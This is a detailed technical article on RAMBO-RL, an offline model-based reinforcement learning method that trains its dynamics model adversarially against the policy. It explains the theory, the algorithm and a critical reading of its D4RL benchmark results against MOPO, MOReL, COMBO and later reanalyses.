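# RAMBO-RL: adversarial model training for offline reinforcement learning, by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes

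## Learning from recorded data, and how a policy exploits a faulty model

RAMBO (Robust Adversarial Model-Based Offline reinforcement learning) is an algorithm that trains a decision-making system from a fixed set of recordings, without further trials in the environment. Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes of the Oxford Robotics Institute introduced it in *RAMBO-RL* (2022), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The algorithm learns a simulator of the environment from the recordings, training it both to reproduce the recorded events and to predict poor results for the system's current behaviour wherever the recordings leave the outcome uncertain. The paper is also a chapter of Rigter's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), which Hawes and Lacerda supervised.

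### Robots and uncertain models

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes tested RAMBO only in simulation, but it belongs to a research programme about real robots. Hawes directs the Oxford Robotics Institute and studies "sequential decision-making under uncertainty, particularly planning with Markov decision processes" (Pembroke College, *Professor Nick Hawes*). He told Ali (2025), in *Oxford Robotics Institute director discusses the truth about AI and robotics*, that his robots have worked autonomously in places including the outside of the JET fusion reactor, the disused Calder Hall power station at Sellafield and the waters of Loch Ness. A robot in such a place cannot learn by making mistakes. Radiation, for example, can disable it or leave it so contaminated that it endangers its operators and can't be sent out again, according to the institute's *Exploring hazardous environments with mobile robots*.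 Hawes's group therefore looks for "planning techniques that are robust to inaccuracies in the learned models" (*Goal Oriented Autonomous Long Lived Systems Research*).

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task in which each decision affects the choices that follow. In the group's *Mission Planning for Mobile Robots with Probabilistic Guarantees*, for example, office robots drive between marked places on a map. A robot's current place is the *state*, and setting off along one of the routes from there is the *action*. The same action can lead to different next states because people get in the way and sensors err. The robots logged whether each drive succeeded and how long it took, and the researchers estimated probabilities from the logs.

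Formally, the process is a tuple $M=(S,A,T,R,\mu_0,\gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward, $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value function* is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

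$$V^\pi_M(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a run that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The usual goal is the policy with the highest value from the starting states.

Given $T$, we can compute that policy, but robots are rarely given $T$. In a March 2020 seminar abstract (University of Oxford, 2020), Hawes separated the parts of a robot's model that designers know for certain from the parts that the robot must learn, either between missions or during them.

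*Reinforcement learning* normally works by trial and error. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner must instead produce the best policy it can from a fixed dataset of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, each made up of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Imitation learning also uses recorded data, but it assumes that an expert produced it. Rigter explains that offline learning can start from mediocre or even random behaviour, as long as every step has a reward. But if the data never covers the regions where good behaviour happens, no algorithm can be expected to find a good policy.

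Model-based methods such as RAMBO use the dataset to fit a *dynamics model* $\hat T$, which predicts the next state and reward. The model is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which selects the model that gives the recorded transitions the highest probability. The policy is then trained inside the model, where a crash uses computing time but does no real damage.

### From a wrong prediction to a wrong policy

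Rigter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple example. The state is a single number and the reward equals the state, so larger states are better. Actions range from −1 to 1, but the recorded actions all lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and the best of them is 0.3. A maximum-likelihood model fits the data well in this range. It has no data outside the range but still makes predictions there, and it happens to predict that an action near 1 leads to the best next state. After 15 iterations of a standard learning algorithm inside the model, the policy chooses actions near 1 and the estimated values are far too high.

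Nothing in the recordings supported that choice. A model fitted to patchy data will overrate some untried actions and underrate others. If a policy picked among them at random, these errors might roughly cancel. But optimisation moves the policy toward the highest-scoring actions, and the untried actions that score highest are disproportionately those the model overrates. This problem, called *model exploitation*, arises from *distributional shift*, the gap between the states and actions in the data and those that the learned policy visits. The gap tends to widen during training because successive updates carry the policy further from the behaviour that produced the data, as Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues point out in *MOReL* (2020).

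An identity that Yu, Thomas and colleagues use in *MOPO* (2020) makes the mechanism exact. Let $\eta_M(\pi)$ be the policy's expected discounted reward in the real environment and $\eta_{\hat M}(\pi)$ the same quantity inside the model, with the same reward function in both. Then

$$\eta_{\hat M}(\pi)-\eta_M(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho^{\pi}_{\hat T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}\big[V^\pi_M(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[V^\pi_M(s')\big]\Big].$$

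The difference in the large brackets is how much the true value of the predicted next state exceeds that of the real one. The outer expectation (strictly, a discounted sum) is over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. So a model can be badly wrong in many places without harm, provided the policy avoids them. But training that maximises $\eta_{\hat M}$ can increase it either by raising the real return or by steering the policy into states where the difference is large.

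When a model overrates an action in online learning, the policy tries that action, gets a poor result, and the new transition corrects the model. Offline learning collects no new transitions, so it can't correct the error this way.

### The recipe RAMBO inherits

RAMBO's training loop comes from model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues designed for the online setting in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). MBPO first trains an *ensemble* of several neural networks, each on a different random resample of the data. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a bell curve over the next state and reward. The width of the curve represents randomness in the environment (*aleatoric* uncertainty), while disagreement between the networks reflects a lack of data (*epistemic* uncertainty). MBPO picks one network at random for each prediction.

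The program then generates *rollouts*, imagined sequences of $k$ steps that start from recorded states. They are short because each prediction takes the previous predicted state as input, so errors compound. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Janner and colleagues found 500-step rollouts too inaccurate for effective learning. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to use but gave worse policies than shorter ones, and rollouts fixed at one step kept much of the method's benefit. The program therefore uses many short rollouts from across the recorded states instead of a few long simulations from the start of the task.

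The policy learns through soft actor-critic, an *actor-critic* algorithm. The critic is a network that estimates the value of taking a given action in a given state. The actor is the policy, and training shifts it toward actions with high estimates. Both learn from a mixture of real and imagined transitions. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual ratio is roughly five to twenty imagined transitions for every real one once the model is trustworthy, and the real ones limit the effect of the model's bias.

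MBPO does not reliably prevent exploitation when the data is fixed. Janner and colleagues found that the returns of a trained Hopper policy in the model and in the real simulator were highly correlated, which suggests that sufficiently short rollouts leave little to exploit, but their policy kept collecting fresh data. Yu and colleagues ran MBPO unchanged on fixed datasets, and it still did much better than soft actor-critic without a model, so it is useful offline. However, the one-dimensional failure above was also a run of MBPO. The damaging error there is in the first imagined step, so shortening the rollout cannot remove it.

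### Penalties, halts and lowered values

Most remedies rely on *pessimism*, deliberately low estimates of value where the data give little evidence. MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from each imagined reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-w\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model's error at that state and action, and $w$ is a weight. If $u$ never falls below the true error and $w$ is large enough, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return, so a policy that scores well under the penalty must do at least that well in reality. The weight that this proof calls for is severe. When no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, it is $\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 times the largest reward at $\gamma=0.99$. An estimated error of one hundredth, measured as the total variation distance between predicted and true next-state probabilities, then wipes out nearly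 all of the largest possible reward.

The proof also needs an oracle $u$ that is guaranteed to bound the error. Nobody has such an oracle for a neural network, so Yu and colleagues use the model's predicted variance instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) still uses this approach, adapting MOPO's penalty to a different learning algorithm for use on physical robots.

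MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, instead classes each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the total variation distance between the predicted and true dynamics is guaranteed to be at most some threshold. An unknown pair sends the rollout to an extra state named HALT, which has a large negative reward and which the rollout cannot leave. The guarantee on model error is again unobtainable in practice, so the practical version applies a cut-off to the disagreement across the ensemble, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Yu and colleagues consider their softer penalty an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states, whereas MOReL would have ended the rollout. A 2026 method, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keeps MOReL's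 construction but ends the rollout without the large negative reward.

MOPO and MOReL depend on accurate estimates of uncertainty. Networks with the same design and similar training data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their predictions then agree, and the penalty disappears where it is needed. Rigter and colleagues cite earlier findings that uncertainty estimates are unreliable for neural networks, and they set out to avoid using such estimates.

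COMBO, a 2021 method with the same first author as MOPO, had already done so. According to Rigter and colleagues, it borrows a technique from offline methods that have no dynamics model, adding a term to the critic's training that lowers its estimates for state-action pairs outside the data. They base their objection on another one-dimensional problem, in which the recorded actions fall into separate clusters. COMBO's estimates for the actions in between were very low from the start, so each cluster became a peak with troughs on either side, and a policy that improves by small steps could get stuck on one of the lower peaks. This toy problem, which comes from the designers of a competing method, shows that a policy can get stuck this way but gives little evidence of how often that happens in larger tasks.

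### Planning against the worst case

The objective behind RAMBO comes from *robust* Markov decision processes. The planner has a set $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate models, any of which might be the true one, and looks for the policy with the best value in its least favourable candidate:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{T\in\mathcal{M}}\;V^\pi_T.$$

The set of candidate models expresses epistemic uncertainty. Randomness within each model counts only through its effect on average return, so a policy that is robust in this sense may still be risky. Robust planning is more often criticized for excessive caution, because a planner may give up performance in nearly every plausible model to do better in a very unlikely one. Exact methods for small problems make this worse because they usually assume that errors at different states and actions are independent, which lets every error take its worst value at once.

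Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes had worked on both difficulties in 2021. One paper sought a policy with low worst-case *regret* over a set of candidate models, where regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for a given model. An early version of the paper described the method as exact under certain assumptions, but Rigter reports that a corrigendum withdrew the claim. The other paper gave the agent a probability distribution over models, which the agent updates as it acts. To guard against both uncertainty about the model and bad luck, it optimised conditional value at risk, the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases.

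Both papers dealt with problems small enough to write out as a table of states. When the model is a neural network, there are far too many candidate models to search for the worst one. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), published by Lerrel Pinto and colleagues in 2017, avoids this search by training a second agent, the adversary, to disturb the first. Depending on the version, the adversary applies forces to the simulated robot, adds noise to the robot's actions or occasionally takes over the controls. The game is zero-sum, so whatever reward one agent gains, the other loses. Training alternates between improving the first agent's policy and improving the adversary's, and the first agent learns to cope with disturbances aimed at its weaknesses.

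RARL was built for online learning, where the adversary disturbs a simulator. An offline learner has only the dynamics model it fitted to the recorded data, and Rigter and colleagues made that model the adversary.

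## How RAMBO trains its model against the policy

An adversary with unlimited control over the dynamics model could make even good policies look worthless, so it needs a limit, which the recorded data can supply. Uehara and Sun (2021) had already defined such a limit in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* and proved performance guarantees for policies trained under it. Rigter and colleagues adopted this formulation and looked for a way to solve it with neural networks.

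### The maximin problem

The starting point is the maximum-likelihood model $\hat T_{\text{MLE}}$. The task is to find the policy with the best value under the worst model that stays close to it on the data:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\hat T\in\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal D}}V^\pi_{\hat T},\qquad \mathcal{M}_{\mathcal D}=\Big\{\hat T:\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat T_{\text{MLE}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)^2\big]\le\xi\Big\}.$$

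Here $V^\pi_{\hat T}$ is the policy's value averaged over the starting states, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. RAMBO's model predicts both the reward and the next state, so a pessimistic model can predict a lower reward or a next state with lower value.

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}$ is an average over recorded state-action pairs. A pair that never occurs in the data adds nothing to this average, so the constraint permits any prediction for it, and the minimisation selects the worst one. In the one-dimensional problem, for example, the recorded actions lie between −0.3 and 0.3. Every model in $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal D}$ must roughly agree with the data inside that range, but some predict a terrible outcome for an action of 1. A policy that relies on that action is scored on the terrible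 outcome.

The constraint limits an average rather than each error, so the model can also be pessimistic on some recorded pairs. With $\xi=0.01$, a model could differ completely from $\hat T_{\text{MLE}}$ on 1 per cent of the recorded pairs if it matched exactly on the rest.

RAMBO's formulation doesn't require the estimate of model error at each state-action pair that MOPO uses to set its penalty, because the data determine where the worst-case model can differ from the fitted one.

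### What an exact solution guarantees

Uehara and Sun choose $\xi$ large enough that the true dynamics $T$ belong to $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal D}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The worst-case value, written $\underline V^\pi$, is then a lower bound on the true value of every policy:

$$\underline V^\pi:=\min_{\hat T\in\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal D}}V^\pi_{\hat T}\;\le\;V^\pi_T.$$

This holds because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any of its members. Anyone who could compute $\underline V^{\hat\pi}$ would know, before deployment, a return that the policy should at least match.

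The other guarantee compares $\hat\pi$ with any competing policy $\pi^*$, called the comparator. The true value of $\hat\pi$ is at least $\underline V^{\hat\pi}$, and $\underline V^{\hat\pi}$ is at least $\underline V^{\pi^*}$ because $\hat\pi$ maximises the worst-case value. It follows that

$$V^{\pi^*}_T-V^{\hat\pi}_T\;\le\;V^{\pi^*}_T-\underline V^{\pi^*}.$$

So the shortfall is at most the gap between the comparator's true value and its pessimistic estimate. Errors in valuing other policies don't affect this bound, even for the overrated policies that ordinary training would have exploited.

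What remains is to bound the model's error along the comparator's own path. For a finite class $\mathcal M$ of candidate models, rewards between 0 and 1, and $n$ recorded transitions, Uehara and Sun obtain

$$V^{\pi^*}_T-V^{\hat\pi}_T\;\le\;\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\ln(c'|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C_{\pi^*}=\max_{T'\in\mathcal M}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(T',T)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(T',T)^2\big]},$$

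where $c$ and $c'$ are fixed constants, $d^{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of state-action pairs that the comparator visits in the real environment, and $\rho$ is the distribution that produced the data.

The coverage coefficient $C_{\pi^*}$ is large when some candidate model can be nearly right on the data but badly wrong where the comparator goes. It never exceeds the largest ratio of $d^{\pi^*}$ to $\rho$. Suppose the comparator spends 20 per cent of its time on pairs that make up 1 per cent of the data, and the ratio is 20 for each of these pairs and no higher elsewhere. Then $C_{\pi^*}$ is at most 20, and the bound is at most about 4.5 times as large as with a coefficient of 1. If the comparator visits a pair that the data never contain, the coefficient can be infinite, in which case the theorem gives no bound for it.

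If the data do not cover the optimal policy, the guarantee still holds relative to the best policy they do cover. Earlier guarantees for model-based learning either required data that covered every policy or applied only to dynamics with a special structure, such as Gaussian process models.

The bound is numerically loose. At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, while no policy can be worth more than 100. The right-hand side drops below 100 only once $n$ exceeds $10{,}000\,c^2\,C_{\pi^*}\ln(c'|\mathcal M|/\delta)$. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what the shortfall depends on than for guaranteeing a particular robot's performance. It also assumes that $\mathcal M$ contains the true dynamics, which nobody can verify for a class of neural networks. Uehara and Sun acknowledge that the maximin step is not computationally efficient.

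### The model gradient

RAMBO replaces the search for the worst model with gradient descent on $\phi$, the weights of the model's networks. This requires the direction in which changing $\phi$ lowers the policy's value. Rigter and colleagues derive it in the same way as the policy gradient theorem, a standard result about how a policy's value changes with the policy's own parameters.

The derivation starts from the recursive form of the value function:

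$$V^\pi_\phi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s',r}\hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\,\big(r+\gamma V^\pi_\phi(s')\big).$$

The weights affect this expression through the probability of the next step and through $V^\pi_\phi(s')$, which depends on the model's later predictions. The product rule gives one term for each. The second contains $\nabla_\phi V^\pi_\phi(s')$, the same kind of gradient one step later, so repeated substitution turns the whole into a discounted sum over all future steps. Writing $\nabla\hat T$ as $\hat T\,\nabla\log\hat T$ then converts the sum into an average that a program can estimate from samples:

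$$\nabla_\phi V^\pi_\phi=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi_\phi,\;a\sim\pi,\;(s',r)\sim\hat T_\phi}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V^\pi_\phi(s')-Q^\pi_\phi(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log\hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\Big].$$

The states come from $d^\pi_\phi$, the discounted distribution of states that the current policy visits in the current model. $Q^\pi_\phi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Subtracting $Q^\pi_\phi$ leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and so their gradients sum to zero, but it makes estimates from small samples less noisy. RAMBO takes both $V$ and $Q$ from the critic it already trains for the policy.

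Suppose the critic assigns a state-action pair a value of 10 and the model samples two successors for it. Counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, one is worth 12 and the other 8, so the factors in the inner brackets are +2 and −2. Gradient descent moves $\phi$ against the gradient, which makes the successor worth 12 less likely and the one worth 8 more likely. If these were the only possible outcomes, each with probability one half, and the update changed their probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55, the pair's expected value would fall from 10 to 9.8. RAMBO's networks predict bell curves instead of a list of outcomes, so the update shifts the centre of the curve toward the worse successor. The critic learns the lower value from later rollouts, and the policy becomes less likely to choose the action if a better one is available.

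The model gradient compares the value of a next state with the average for its state-action pair, much as an ordinary policy gradient compares the value of an action with the average for its state. Rigter and colleagues point out that the model can be viewed as an adversary's policy, whose "state" is the pair $(s,a)$ and whose "action" is the choice of next state and reward. RAMBO is therefore a form of robust adversarial reinforcement learning that needs no separate adversary network.

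The average also covers only the states the current policy reaches in the model and the actions it takes there. An overrated action that the policy never takes produces no adversarial gradient of its own, and the correction begins once the policy starts taking it.

### The loss, and why its weight is small

Following the model gradient alone would spoil the predictions everywhere, including on the data. The textbook remedy is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on violations of the constraint that rises until the constraint holds. Rigter and colleagues keep the weight constant instead. They also attach it to the value term, which makes the learning rate easier to set, and replace the distance from $\hat T_{\text{MLE}}$ with the usual likelihood loss. The result is

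$$\mathcal L_\phi=\lambda V^\pi_\phi-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\hat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\big].$$

Minimising the first term lowers the policy's value, and minimising the second fits the model to the data. Since $\lambda$ multiplies the value, a small $\lambda$ corresponds to a strict constraint. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.0003 is equivalent to weighting the data term by about 3,300.

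A simplified case shows why the weight can be so small and still have a large effect. Let the model predict a single number with mean $\mu$ and fixed variance $\sigma^2$, let the recorded outcomes have mean $m$, and let the policy's value rise by $g$ for each unit of $\mu$. Up to a constant, the loss is

$$\lambda g\mu+\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is lowest at $\mu=m-\lambda g\sigma^2$. With $g=\sigma=1$ and $\lambda=0.0003$, the adversary shifts the prediction by 0.0003, which is negligible. With $\lambda=1$ it would shift it by a full standard deviation, and the model would be wrong about events on record. Where there are no data, the quadratic term is missing and nothing stops $\mu$ from falling. There $\lambda$ determines only how fast it falls. A real network is less clear-cut, because the same weights produce predictions on both sides of the boundary.

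This is also why $\lambda$ can be too small. Rigter and colleagues found that the model then changes too slowly for adversarial training to have any effect, and that too large a value can make training unstable.

To make one value of $\lambda$ suit tasks with different scales, RAMBO standardises each dimension of the state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It also standardises the bracketed factors in the model gradient within each batch, so +2 and −2 in a batch of two would become +1 and −1.

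### The algorithm step by step

1. **Fit the model.** The program trains seven networks by maximum likelihood, each with four layers of 200 units. It keeps the five with the lowest error on 1,000 transitions held back from training.
2. **Generate rollouts.** Starting from recorded states, it runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps, with $k$ equal to 2 or 5. For each rollout it picks one of the five networks at random. It stores the imagined transitions and discards those from older iterations.
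3. **Update the agent.** Soft actor-critic makes 1,000 gradient updates to the policy and critic. Each batch has 256 transitions, half recorded and half imagined.
4. **Update the model.** The program makes 1,000 gradient updates to all five networks with the loss above. Each update uses 256 recorded transitions for the likelihood term and 256 imagined ones for the model gradient.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat 2,000 times, so the agent and the model each receive two million updates. One run took 24 to 30 hours on half of an Nvidia T4 graphics processor.

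For each benchmark dataset, Rigter and colleagues tried three combinations of rollout length and adversarial weight: $(2,\,0.0003)$, $(5,\,0.0003)$ and $(5,\,0)$. A weight of 0 removes the adversarial training, so the model keeps training on the data alone. Like earlier methods, RAMBO uses an ensemble of networks, but it does not use their disagreement as a penalty.

### Two one-dimensional tests

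On the problem with recorded actions between −0.3 and 0.3, plain model-based training produced a policy that chose actions near 1. Rigter and colleagues ran RAMBO on the same data for 15 iterations. The adversarially trained model still predicted the recorded transitions accurately, but it predicted next states with low values for actions outside the range. The critic's estimates for those actions fell too, and the policy settled on an action of about 0.3, the best in the data. It did not learn whether some unrecorded action would have been better, because the data don't show what those actions lead to.

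This run used $\lambda=0.03$, a hundred times the non-zero weight in the benchmark runs. It shows the mechanism clearly but does not prove that the effect is equally strong at 0.0003.

In Single Transition, a problem on which COMBO's policy can get stuck, the agent takes one action between −1 and 1, receives a reward and stops. The recorded actions form narrow clusters near −0.7, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, with average rewards of 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5 respectively. Actions well away from these clusters earn 0.5. Rigter and colleagues tried five strengths of COMBO's pessimism, including some weaker than COMBO's designers had used, and kept the best. They again ran RAMBO with $\lambda=0.03$.

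After 50 iterations, RAMBO's average reward over 20 random seeds was 1.49 (standard deviation 0.05), compared with 1.41 (standard deviation 0.12) for COMBO ($p=0.005$). In the COMBO run plotted in the paper, the policy had stopped at the cluster worth 1.25. The averages and standard deviations are consistent with COMBO stopping there in about seven of its 20 runs, RAMBO stopping there in one, and all the other runs reaching the best cluster.

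Rigter and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. After five iterations, RAMBO's value estimates for the actions between clusters were still too high, and they fell only as the adversary changed the model. The policy could therefore cross the gaps early in training, whereas COMBO's low estimates prevented this from the start. The plotted value curves fit this account, but the experiment did not isolate timing from the other differences between the algorithms. Introducing COMBO's pessimism gradually would do so, and they suggest that kind of change for future work. They also acknowledge that RAMBO may need more iterations to find a good policy.

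### Where the implementation departs from the theorem

The early optimism that helps RAMBO in this task also shows that its critic does not compute the worst-case value $\underline V^\pi$ throughout training. Worst-case estimates could exceed the true values only if $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal D}$ left out the true dynamics, which is unlikely.

RAMBO simplifies the maximin problem in several ways. It never sets $\xi$ or checks whether the model is still inside $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal D}$. Because $\lambda$ is fixed by hand, how far the model strays from the data depends on the dataset and on how steeply the value changes. RAMBO also measures closeness to the data with a likelihood loss instead of the squared total variation distance.

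The optimisation is approximate as well. RAMBO alternates gradient steps on the policy and the model, and each step on one changes the optimisation problem for the other. In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that this procedure has no formal guarantee of convergence, and propose policy updates that account for the model's response.

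The model gradient assumes full discounted runs from the task's starting states and exact values for the current model, but RAMBO's rollouts start from recorded states and last only two or five steps. Its critic trains on half real transitions and half model-generated ones, some from slightly earlier versions of the model, so its value estimates reflect a mix of real and adversarial dynamics.

The guarantees apply to an exact solution of the maximin problem, and no proof extends them to the policy that the program returns.

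Uehara and Sun also analyse a variant called CPPO-LR, which replaces the total variation constraint with a likelihood condition: a model is admissible if its average log-likelihood on the data is within a set margin of the best. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues call Lemmas 6 and 7 of this analysis incorrect, without identifying the error.

The total variation version that Rigter and colleagues cite is not affected. Its proof for finite model classes uses neither lemma. It combines an error bound for maximum-likelihood estimation, a standard concentration inequality and the coverage coefficient. Rigter and colleagues quote an extension to infinite classes, which instead builds on a general theorem about maximum-likelihood estimation.

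The loss that RAMBO minimises is nevertheless closer to CPPO-LR, because applying a fixed Lagrange multiplier to the likelihood condition gives the same loss, up to scaling and a constant. If the lemmas are wrong, the published proof for the variant closest to the implementation fails. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound for a related constraint, which limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of the difference between distributions) from the maximum-likelihood model. The leading error term in that bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of transitions rather than the square root, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data rather than four. This bound, too, is for an exact solution.

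## What the benchmarks show, and what the adversarial training added

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets from simulators. Twelve of the datasets involve three robots that earn reward for moving forward: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and the one-legged Hopper. Each robot has four datasets. *Random* records a policy that acts at random, *medium* comes from a policy whose training stopped early, *medium-replay* holds the experience that this policy gathered while learning, and *medium-expert* is half medium and half expert data. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, so an expert would total 1,200 over the twelve datasets.

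Six more datasets come from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must walk through a maze and earns a reward only when it reaches the goal. The AntMaze score is the percentage of successful runs. For every dataset and setting, Rigter and colleagues trained five policies from different random seeds. They averaged each policy's score over the last ten training iterations, with ten test runs in each.

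### The scores in 2022

RAMBO had the highest total on the robot datasets, 826.2. MOReL followed with 773.0, COMBO with 769.7 and conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method without a dynamics model, with 767.4. The averages over the three robots show where the lead came from:

| Dataset type | RAMBO | MOReL | COMBO | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.4 | 38.8 | 21.2 | 9.6 |
| Medium | 85.8 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 66.5 |
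| Medium-replay | 83.5 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 77.4 |
| Medium-expert | 81.8 | 85.9 | 99.1 | 102.3 |

RAMBO did best on recordings of mediocre behaviour. It scored slightly lower on medium-expert data than on medium data, although half of the medium-expert recordings came from an expert. Rigter and colleagues are less concerned about this weakness because imitating the best 10 per cent of the recorded runs beats offline reinforcement learning on such data. A user would still have to judge in advance whether the recordings were good enough to imitate.

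Across the six AntMaze tasks, RAMBO scored a total of 67.0 out of a possible 600. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which doesn't use a dynamics model, scored 378.0, and plain imitation of the whole dataset scored 120.0. MOPO and MOReL scored zero on every task. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in a learned model may be too aggressive and collide with the walls.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes ran only RAMBO themselves and took the competitors' scores from earlier papers, which makes some of the gaps unreliable, most clearly the one between RAMBO and MOPO, an older penalty method. MOPO's total in the 2022 comparison was 413.4, half of RAMBO's. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran both methods with newer code in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, and MOPO totalled 769.6 and RAMBO 804.1. The scores that Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) list in *The Edge-of-Reach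 Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* add up to 844.0 for MOPO and 812.4 for RAMBO. Much of RAMBO's large lead over MOPO therefore came from the particular MOPO results in the 2022 table.

### Choosing the settings without trials

For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tested all three settings of rollout length and adversarial weight in the simulator and reported the best result. Most work on model-based offline learning did the same, but choosing settings this way relies on trials in the environment, which an offline learner is supposed to do without.

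They therefore also tried a rule that needs no trials. It adds the critic's average value estimate at the end of training to the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations, and selects the setting with the smallest sum. They reasoned that a well-regularised critic should give low and stable estimates. With settings chosen this way and five new seeds per dataset, the total was 785.5.

The rule and the online trials chose the same setting for six of the twelve datasets. On those six, the new seeds totalled 519.0 and the original seeds 512.9, so there is little sign that reporting the best of three settings had inflated the scores through luck. The loss came from the other six datasets, where the rule picked a worse setting. RAMBO's score of 785.5 was still 12.5 points ahead of MOReL's, but that margin is well within the standard deviation of 40.4 between seeds.

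### Switching the adversary off

Rigter and colleagues removed the adversarial training by setting λ to 0, while keeping each dataset's chosen rollout length. The total score on the robot tasks fell from 826.2 to 694.4. They describe adversarial training as crucial to RAMBO's strong results.

On four of the twelve robot datasets (HalfCheetah random and Walker2D random, medium and medium-replay), RAMBO scored best with λ = 0, so its reported results there involved no adversarial training. Allowing only the two settings with λ = 0.0003 would have lowered the total by about 41 points. On AntMaze, 42.0 of RAMBO's 67.0 points came from runs without adversarial training.

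The drop from 826.2 to 694.4 also compares the best of three settings with a single alternative. Rigter and colleagues published the score for every setting, which allows a more even comparison at a rollout length of 5. The totals below are a calculation from their table:

| Robot (four datasets each) | λ = 0.0003 | λ = 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 278.4 | 273.1 | +5.3 |
| Hopper | 290.9 | 176.9 | +114.0 |
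| Walker2D | 170.8 | 234.2 | −63.4 |
| Total | 740.1 | 684.2 | +55.9 |

The adversarial term improved the score on all four Hopper datasets and worsened it on all four Walker2D datasets. With five seeds per setting, the standard error of the overall difference is about 44 points, so the net gain of 55.9 points could be due to chance.

Some individual differences are clearer. On Hopper medium-replay, the score was 93.5 with the adversary and 36.7 without it, with standard deviations of about 10. On Walker2D medium, it was 76.8 with the adversary and 86.9 without, with standard deviations below 5. The Walker2D medium-expert scores, 31.7 and 50.8, have standard deviations of 49.8 and 57.8, too large to support a conclusion. The adversary seems to have raised scores substantially on two Hopper datasets, medium and medium-replay, and to have had little effect or done some harm elsewhere. Rigter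 and colleagues suggest that future work identify which problems do not need this regularisation.

### Larger adversarial weights

Qiao and colleagues varied the adversarial term's weight, λ, on nine of the robot datasets, trying 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1. The three smallest values gave almost the same scores and value estimates. At 0.05 and 0.1, the value estimates fell sharply and performance collapsed. The adversarial term's gradient exploded on two of the nine datasets at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1.

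The collapse fits Rigter and colleagues' warning about large values of λ, which they had also seen drive the critic's estimates extremely low. The sweep also shows that any useful range of λ is narrow. Below that range the adversary has no visible effect, and a tenfold increase from 0.005 makes training collapse.

Qiao and colleagues found no effect at small values of λ, which conflicts with the 2022 Hopper scores, where raising λ from 0 to 0.0003 nearly doubled the result on medium data and more than doubled it on medium-replay. They used a different implementation and trained for one million steps instead of two million, and either change could matter. If Hopper already learns well in the newer code without an adversary, a small λ would have no failure to correct.

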